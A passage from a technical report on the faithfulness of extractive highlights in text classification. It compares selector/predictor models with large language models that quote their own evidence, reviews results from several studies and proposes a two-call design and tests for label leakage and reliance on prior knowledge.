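The constraint lowers scores on Movies by 1.0 to 3.5 points, much as in 2020. It lowers scores on INAS by 2.3 to 15.8 points, and the designs with extra mechanisms to prevent bad highlights do worst. One possible reason is that some abstracts address more than one hypothesis, while each of these models chooses a single highlight for all of them. The ranking on INAS may be unreliable because the dataset is small and, as Brinner and Zarrieß note, results on it vary a lot between training runs.

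Their own model scored .975 on Movies and .777 on INAS, at least as well as the full-text classifier. It avoids the accuracy loss by labeling the full text while marking the important words for each class, so it can't guarantee that the unmarked words had no effect on the label.

The most favourable recent result is from Dai and Goebel, whose largest BERT model lost only 0.2 points on IMDb when using a tenth of the text. But this is another test of telling positive film reviews from negative ones, the kind of task on which relying on highlights has always reduced accuracy very little.

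Neither study compares a two-part model with a large language model that reads the full text, an alternative many developers would now consider. The BERT results can't settle how that comparison would turn out. In Dai and Goebel's experiments, larger encoders lost less accuracy when they had to rely on highlights, which suggests that the constraint might reduce a stronger model's accuracy very little. But a stronger model may also be better at combining evidence scattered across a long document, and a short highlight would remove that advantage.

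### A fair comparison

Many of these results are hard to compare because several things change at once. A good experiment would change only the predictor's input, from the full text to the highlight.

The full-text model and the two-part model need the same pretrained network and equal effort in tuning. Otherwise the result mixes the loss from the constraint with the gain from a better network. A developer also needs a comparison with the best full-text model available. In the 2022 experiments, HardKuma scored 4.1 points lower on SST than a full-text LSTM. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that HardKuma did not improve when they gave it BERT, whereas the full-text model rose from 81.7 with the LSTM to 90.1 with BERT. A developer who could use BERT would therefore lose 12.5 points by choosing HardKuma.

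Experiments should compare two-part designs that keep the same share of the text, and should repeat the comparison at several shares, because a single share can make any design's loss of accuracy look small or large. The reported length has to include everything that reaches the predictor, including partly masked words and unmasked questions. Researchers who report only the best length should choose it on separate validation texts.

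Joint training can produce anything from a good model to a useless one depending on the random seed, so results should include the average accuracy and full range over several seeds. They should also include a margin of error for the difference in accuracy from a model that reads the full text, since "no significant difference" may only mean that there were too few runs. More seeds don't make up for a small test set. With 1,821 test sentences, as in SST, an accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard error of 0.7 points. The usual Movies split has 200 test reviews, so one point of accuracy is two reviews.

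**Random highlights.** Researchers should train the same predictor on random highlights of the same length and shape. If $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{sel}}$ and $A_{\text{rand}}$ are the accuracies with full text, selected words and random words, then

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{sel}} - A_{\text{rand}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{rand}}}$$

is the share of the possible improvement over random highlights that the selector achieves. Suppose the accuracies are 95, 94 and 93 per cent. The highlight costs only one point, but $R$ is 0.5, so the selector achieves just half of what it could. FRESH's .94 on Movies may be a case like this, since random spans of the same length were enough for people to label most reviews correctly. The accuracy table from Jain and colleagues has no such baseline, so it can't show how much of the .94 is due to good selection.

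Scores from deletion tests cannot replace this experiment. Chrysostomou and Aletras checked whether scoring methods with better sufficiency and comprehensiveness also made FRESH more accurate, and found a significant correlation in only four of 36 cases. Each case included only five scoring methods, so only a nearly perfect correlation would have been significant, and a weaker one may exist. But random scores sometimes did as well as real ones on the deletion tests in new domains, so they recommend including a random baseline in those tests too.

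Finally, to test for leakage, an independent model trained on randomly masked texts should label the same highlights, as in the earlier test for private codes. Suppose the full-text model is 92 per cent accurate, the two-part model 91 per cent and the independent model 84 per cent. Using highlights appears to lower accuracy by only one point, but up to seven points of the two-part model's accuracy may depend on information conveyed by which words were selected.

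Some of those seven points may arise because the independent model is worse at reading short fragments. To check, researchers can also give it the random highlights and compare its accuracy with that of the predictor trained on them. Random highlights carry no code, so any gap between the two models measures the difference in skill. If that gap is two points, about five of the seven still suggest leakage, and the cost is realistically closer to six points than to one.

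## Built-in highlights with large language models

A large language model can label a review without training on that task, and if the prompt asks for evidence, it will usually quote a few words of the review too. The output looks like that of a two-part model, with a label next to some words from the text. But the exclusion guarantee doesn't hold, because the model read the whole review before it produced the label.

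### Why a quotation excludes nothing

A language model writes its response one token at a time, and each new token can attend to everything before it, including the whole document. If the prompt asks for the label first, the quotation comes too late to influence it. Asking for the quotation first lets the label depend on it, but the label can still depend on every other word of the document. In the invented film review from an earlier section, a language model could quote "disappointed" and still label the review negative because of "Iran".

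Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, accept this and call such explanations "intrinsically unfaithful". They ask whether a wrong quotation is a sign of a wrong label, which would still help someone checking the model's decisions. In their invented example, a model removes a comment that uses a swear word to praise a restaurant's barbecue. A moderator may believe the model's explanation that the comment is a personal attack, but can see the mistake if the model quotes the comment instead.

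### What GPT-4 and Gemini quoted

Elbakian and Carton tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 texts from each of five datasets. MultiRC and Evidence Inference appeared earlier in this report. SciFact pairs scientific claims with abstracts, HealthFC pairs health claims with medical reviews or trial reports, and WikiAttack contains Wikipedia comments, some of which are personal attacks. Each prompt included two worked examples per label. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained no exact quotation from the text when the prompt asked for evidence before the label. It also shows the percentage of labels that were correct when the evidence came first and when the label came first.

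| Dataset | No valid quotation, GPT-4 | No valid quotation, Gemini | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, evidence first | Gemini, label first | Gemini, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 2.0 | 2.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack | 0.0 | 4.3 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 40.3 | 25.0 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
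| HealthFC | 15.3 | 0.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

Both models quoted short texts reliably but often failed on the long articles in Evidence Inference. The test is also lenient, because a response with one real and one invented quotation would pass.

Elbakian and Carton write in their introduction that the order doesn't matter, but they later report significant differences for GPT-4 on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. In all three, accuracy was higher with the label first. Gemini showed no significant differences.

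The evidence-first accuracies exclude every response without a valid quotation. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4's 88.8 per cent means 159 correct labels out of 179, with the other 121 texts left out. Elbakian and Carton attribute a 7.9-point gain over a label-only prompt to the request for evidence. But the 121 excluded texts may have been harder, so some or all of the gain may come from leaving them out.

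They also found that quotations matched human marks much less closely when the label was wrong. For GPT-4 on SciFact, the average overlap was 0.76 for correct labels and 0.11 for wrong ones. Some of this gap probably comes from how people marked the data. On WikiAttack, they marked evidence only in comments that were attacks, so if a model wrongly labels a harmless comment as an attack and quotes part of it, the quotation can't match any marks. GPT-4's scores fit this explanation. Its recall was almost the same for correct and wrong labels (0.94 and 0.92), while its precision fell from 0.85 to 0.18.

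### Training for better self-explanations

Training might bring a model's stated evidence closer to what it really uses, but nobody knows the true explanations, so there are no correct examples to train on. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) made substitute examples by hiding one word of each text at a time and measuring how far the probability of the model's own prediction fell. This fall is essentially the comprehensiveness score of a one-word highlight. The word with the largest fall became the training target, which they call "pseudo-faithful". For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the target is "hate". They built two other kinds of target from the same word: a copy of the text with the word hidden, and a copy with the word replaced to reverse the label, such as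 "I love waking up early".

They trained two sizes of Tulu-2, an open model based on Llama 2, on three classification tasks. An explanation passed their test if making the change it implied, such as hiding the named word, changed the model's prediction. Training raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and kind of explanation. When the models classified Twitter posts as positive or negative and named one word as the explanation, the rate rose from 12.0 to 30.0 per cent for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 25.5 per cent for the larger one. The larger model's explanations also improved on the two tasks it hadn't been trained on, by 7.2 and 4.4 points.

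This test doesn't allow a pass rate much above 30 per cent. In a sample of 1,000 posts, the training targets passed 34.2 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30.4 per cent for the larger. With two labels, if hiding the most influential word doesn't change the prediction, hiding any other single word won't either. So no one-word explanation could have passed for about two-thirds of the posts.

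The gains may also be partly due to less stable predictions. The larger model's accuracy on AGNews fell from 81.5 to 59.7 per cent after it was trained to name important words in news items, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy. A model with less confident predictions may change its labels more easily, whichever word is hidden. Hiding randomly chosen words for comparison would show how much this contributes to the gains.

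In any case, the trained model still reads the whole text before it labels it, so the training can't provide an exclusion guarantee.

### One call to select, another to answer

A developer can get the guarantee from a language model without any training by using it twice.

1. A program splits the document into numbered sentences.
2. The first call receives the numbered document and returns a list of sentence numbers.
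3. The program discards everything else from the first call, copies the chosen sentences from the document in their original order, and puts them into a fixed prompt.
4. The second call starts with an empty context, receives only this prompt and returns the label.

The first call is the selector and the second is the predictor. Two documents that lead to the same second prompt get the same label probabilities. As with FRESH, the guarantee covers only the predictor's label, so the developer has to display the label from the second call.

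The second prompt must contain nothing that depends on the document except the chosen sentences. A title, a file name, a star rating or the first call's reasoning would each add information from outside the highlight. The worked examples must be the same for every document, because selecting ones similar to the document would make the selection depend on the hidden text. The prompt must also include the question for MultiRC or the claim for SciFact.

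Returning sentence numbers is safer than returning quotations, since a model may misquote or invent text. If the first call does return quotations, the program should check that each one occurs in the document. If the first call also rewrites sentences so that they make sense alone, it may bring in words from other sentences, which then need highlighting as well. For example, it might replace "it" and "them" in "It did not help them" with the names of a drug and a group of patients.

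Programs often cache a model's internal states to avoid recomputing them. Reusing the states for the fixed opening of the second prompt is safe, because a model that processes text from left to right computes them before it reaches the selected sentences. Reusing the states that the first call computed for those sentences would break the guarantee, as an earlier section explained. The second call also needs to run without conversation history, stored memories, file access or web search, because any of these could reintroduce the document.

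The guarantee comes from leaving the other sentences out of the second call's prompt. Telling the model to "use only these sentences" doesn't add to it. If the prompt contains the whole document, the program can't enforce that instruction.

An engineer can run the scrambling test from an earlier section even if the model's weights are secret. As long as the chosen sentence numbers stay fixed, the second prompt should be identical character for character. The labels may still differ between runs if the model samples its answers at random, so the engineer should compare probabilities or many repeated answers.

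### What a blocked path leaves behind

A second call takes extra time and money, but having the model write the quotation and the label in one call, with the label's attention to the document blocked, has the same fault as late masking. If the model reads "not good" and then quotes "good", the vector at the quoted word may already hold −2, so the label is negative despite the block. A separate call that receives only "good" gives +1.

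Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, use this kind of block for a different purpose. Their models answer a question after writing out some reasoning, and they want the question to influence the answer only through that reasoning. While the model writes the answer, their program sets the attention scores between the answer and the question to −∞ in every layer. Let $z$ be the question, $x$ the written reasoning and $h$ the internal states at the positions of the reasoning. With the block in place,

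$$p(y \mid z, h) = p(y \mid h), \qquad \text{but } h = g(z, x) .$$

Once $h$ is fixed, the question has no further effect on the answer $y$. But the model computed $h$ while it could attend to the question, so $h$ can hold information that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues state that the block doesn't remove this information. That is acceptable for their purpose because they count anything in these states as part of the reasoning, but it isn't acceptable for a highlight, where a reader sees only the words.

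The experiments still show how much a direct path matters. On a set of easy science questions, replacing all of an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model's reasoning with dots changed only 4.2 per cent of its answers, so the model hardly needed the reasoning it wrote before answering. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to follow its reasoning, using examples with altered questions and altered reasoning. This training alone raised the figure to 7.8 per cent, far less than the structural change of blocking the direct path, which alone raised it to 61.0 per cent. Using both raised it to 63.6 per cent.

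Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the question and having the model answer from the written reasoning alone, which is close to the two-call design. Deletion was slightly less accurate than the block, at 93.8 against 94.4 per cent on the easy questions and 85.6 against 86.8 per cent on a harder set. They report that it also did worse on most of their faithfulness tests. On the easy questions, changing the question but not the reasoning altered 20.2 per cent of the answers with deletion and 0.2 per cent with the block.

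This result is hard to understand, because a model that never receives the question can't respond to a change in it. Random sampling or changes to the answer options might explain some of the altered answers. Deletion removes both the question and the states that depend on it, so the result isn't good evidence that blocking attention excludes more than deletion does.

### Answering from the evidence alone

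Elbakian and Carton included a condition that resembles the second call. The models received only the evidence that people had marked, along with the claim or question if there was one. In another condition, the models received the document with the marked evidence removed. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with GPT-4 first and Gemini second.

| Dataset | Whole document | Marked evidence only | Document without marked evidence |
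|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 / 89.2 | 82.7 / 79.7 | 66.3 / 66.6 |
| SciFact | 84.3 / 82.0 | 90.7 / 89.0 | 63.3 / 58.7 |
| WikiAttack | 77.7 / 70.3 | 91.7 / 90.1 | 53.3 / 56.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 / 76.7 | 92.0 / 89.3 | 72.1 / 69.8 |
| HealthFC | 73.3 / 78.7 | 85.0 / 86.3 | 67.7 / 68.7 |

On four of the five datasets, both models did better with the marked evidence than with the whole document, so a strong model can answer well from the right few sentences. On MultiRC, where the answer often depends on several sentences, their scores fell by 6.6 and 9.5 points.

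These figures are probably too optimistic for a real two-call system, because people chose the evidence, and their choice can reveal the label. On WikiAttack, only attacks have marked evidence. If the models received an empty text for every harmless comment, that alone would reveal the label, and the gains of 14 and 20 points may come largely from this.

A pretrained predictor can also use knowledge from its pretraining. In one SciFact example, the claim is that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells. When GPT-4 received the whole abstract, it wrongly answered that the abstract contained no relevant information. When it received only a sentence stating that such cells can display "markedly different phenotypes", it correctly answered that the evidence contradicts the claim. But a model that learned some biology in pretraining could reject the claim without using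 the sentence. The exclusion guarantee would still hold, even though the highlighted sentence had no effect on the answer.

We can't tell from the last column of the table how often this happens. Both models still labelled more than two-thirds of the HealthFC claims correctly with the marked evidence removed. Elbakian and Carton attribute such correct answers to other evidence in the document, but the models may also have learned the answers during training.

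If the second call receives a sentence from a famous film review, the model may even reproduce the critic's verdict from its training data. Changing the hidden sentences in the current copy would not affect the prediction, as the guarantee requires, but it would be wrong to conclude that the rest of the review played no role.

Two more runs can detect reliance on prior knowledge. In one, the second call receives the claim without any sentences. If accuracy is 85 per cent with the sentences and 75 without them, the highlights account for only 10 points. The other reverses the evidence, for example by changing "markedly different" to "nearly identical" in the sentence about cells. A predictor that relies on the sentence should change its answer.

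### A selector that already knows the answer

The first call can often label the document by itself, so it can pick sentences that lead the second call to the same label. There are 1,140 ways to choose three sentences from 20, enough to convey about 10 bits. If the program kept the sentences in the order the first call listed them, there would be 6,840 possibilities, or nearly 13 bits.

The two calls weren't trained together, so a private code is less likely than a dominant selector, which a careless prompt can create. If the prompt tells the first call to "select the evidence for your answer", the model will decide on an answer and leave out whatever contradicts it. Asking for all relevant sentences on both sides, without mentioning an answer, should reduce this, but the program can't verify that the model complied.

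SciFact has a label for abstracts that contain no relevant information. If the first call selects no sentences, the second call can hardly give any other label, so the first call alone determines the label. The empty highlight then shows none of the sentences that led to that label. A developer could require the first call to select at least one sentence from every document, so that the second call has text to classify.

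### Small selectors and Llama

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, by Liu and colleagues, compares small two-part recurrent networks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama received either two worked examples or additional training on the labels, then gave a label with a highlight. The small networks were trained on the same reviews. *Breaking Free from MMI*, also by Liu and colleagues, makes the same comparison on four of the six datasets. Its Llama scores are identical to those in the first paper, so the two papers count as one test of Llama. The table gives the F1 scores for overlap with human marks.

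| Aspect | A2I, about 10% of the text | Norm criterion, about 15% | Llama, two examples | Llama, trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 57.8 | 72.7 | 15.7 | 60.2 |
| Beer aroma | 66.6 | 68.7 | 20.6 | 59.8 |
| Beer palate | 62.0 | – | 16.4 | 50.4 |
| Hotel location | 51.7 | – | 51.6 | 46.8 |
| Hotel service | 47.1 | 48.6 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 36.4 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 39.9 |

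Small selectors trained for one task did about as well as a language model with eight billion parameters, and clearly better on the aroma and palate of beer. But the highlights differed in length. Liu and colleagues didn't limit the length of Llama's highlights because they considered language models bad at counting. For beer appearance, the published precision and recall imply that Llama, after training on the labels, highlighted only about 10 per cent of the text. A2I scored slightly lower than Llama with highlights of about the same length, so the norm criterion's lead on appearance may come partly from its longer highlights.

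The low scores with two examples may be due to a misunderstanding of the task. In one published response, Llama had to judge a beer's appearance but quoted praise for its "nice bitter dry aftertaste". A prompt that explained more clearly which remarks count might have raised the score considerably.

Liu and colleagues don't report Llama's accuracy, because many of its responses contained no clear label. After Llama was trained on the labels, about half of its responses on two of the hotel datasets still had this problem. The comparison therefore covers only plausibility.

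Llama-3.1-8B was also a small model when it came out in 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. They would probably follow the instructions better, but these results can't show whether they would choose better highlights. To find out, researchers could have a current model and a small trained selector choose the same number of sentences, then give each selection to the same predictor in a separate call. Accuracy would then measure how useful the selected sentences are to a model that can't read the rest, as long as the researchers also test for label leakage and prior knowledge.
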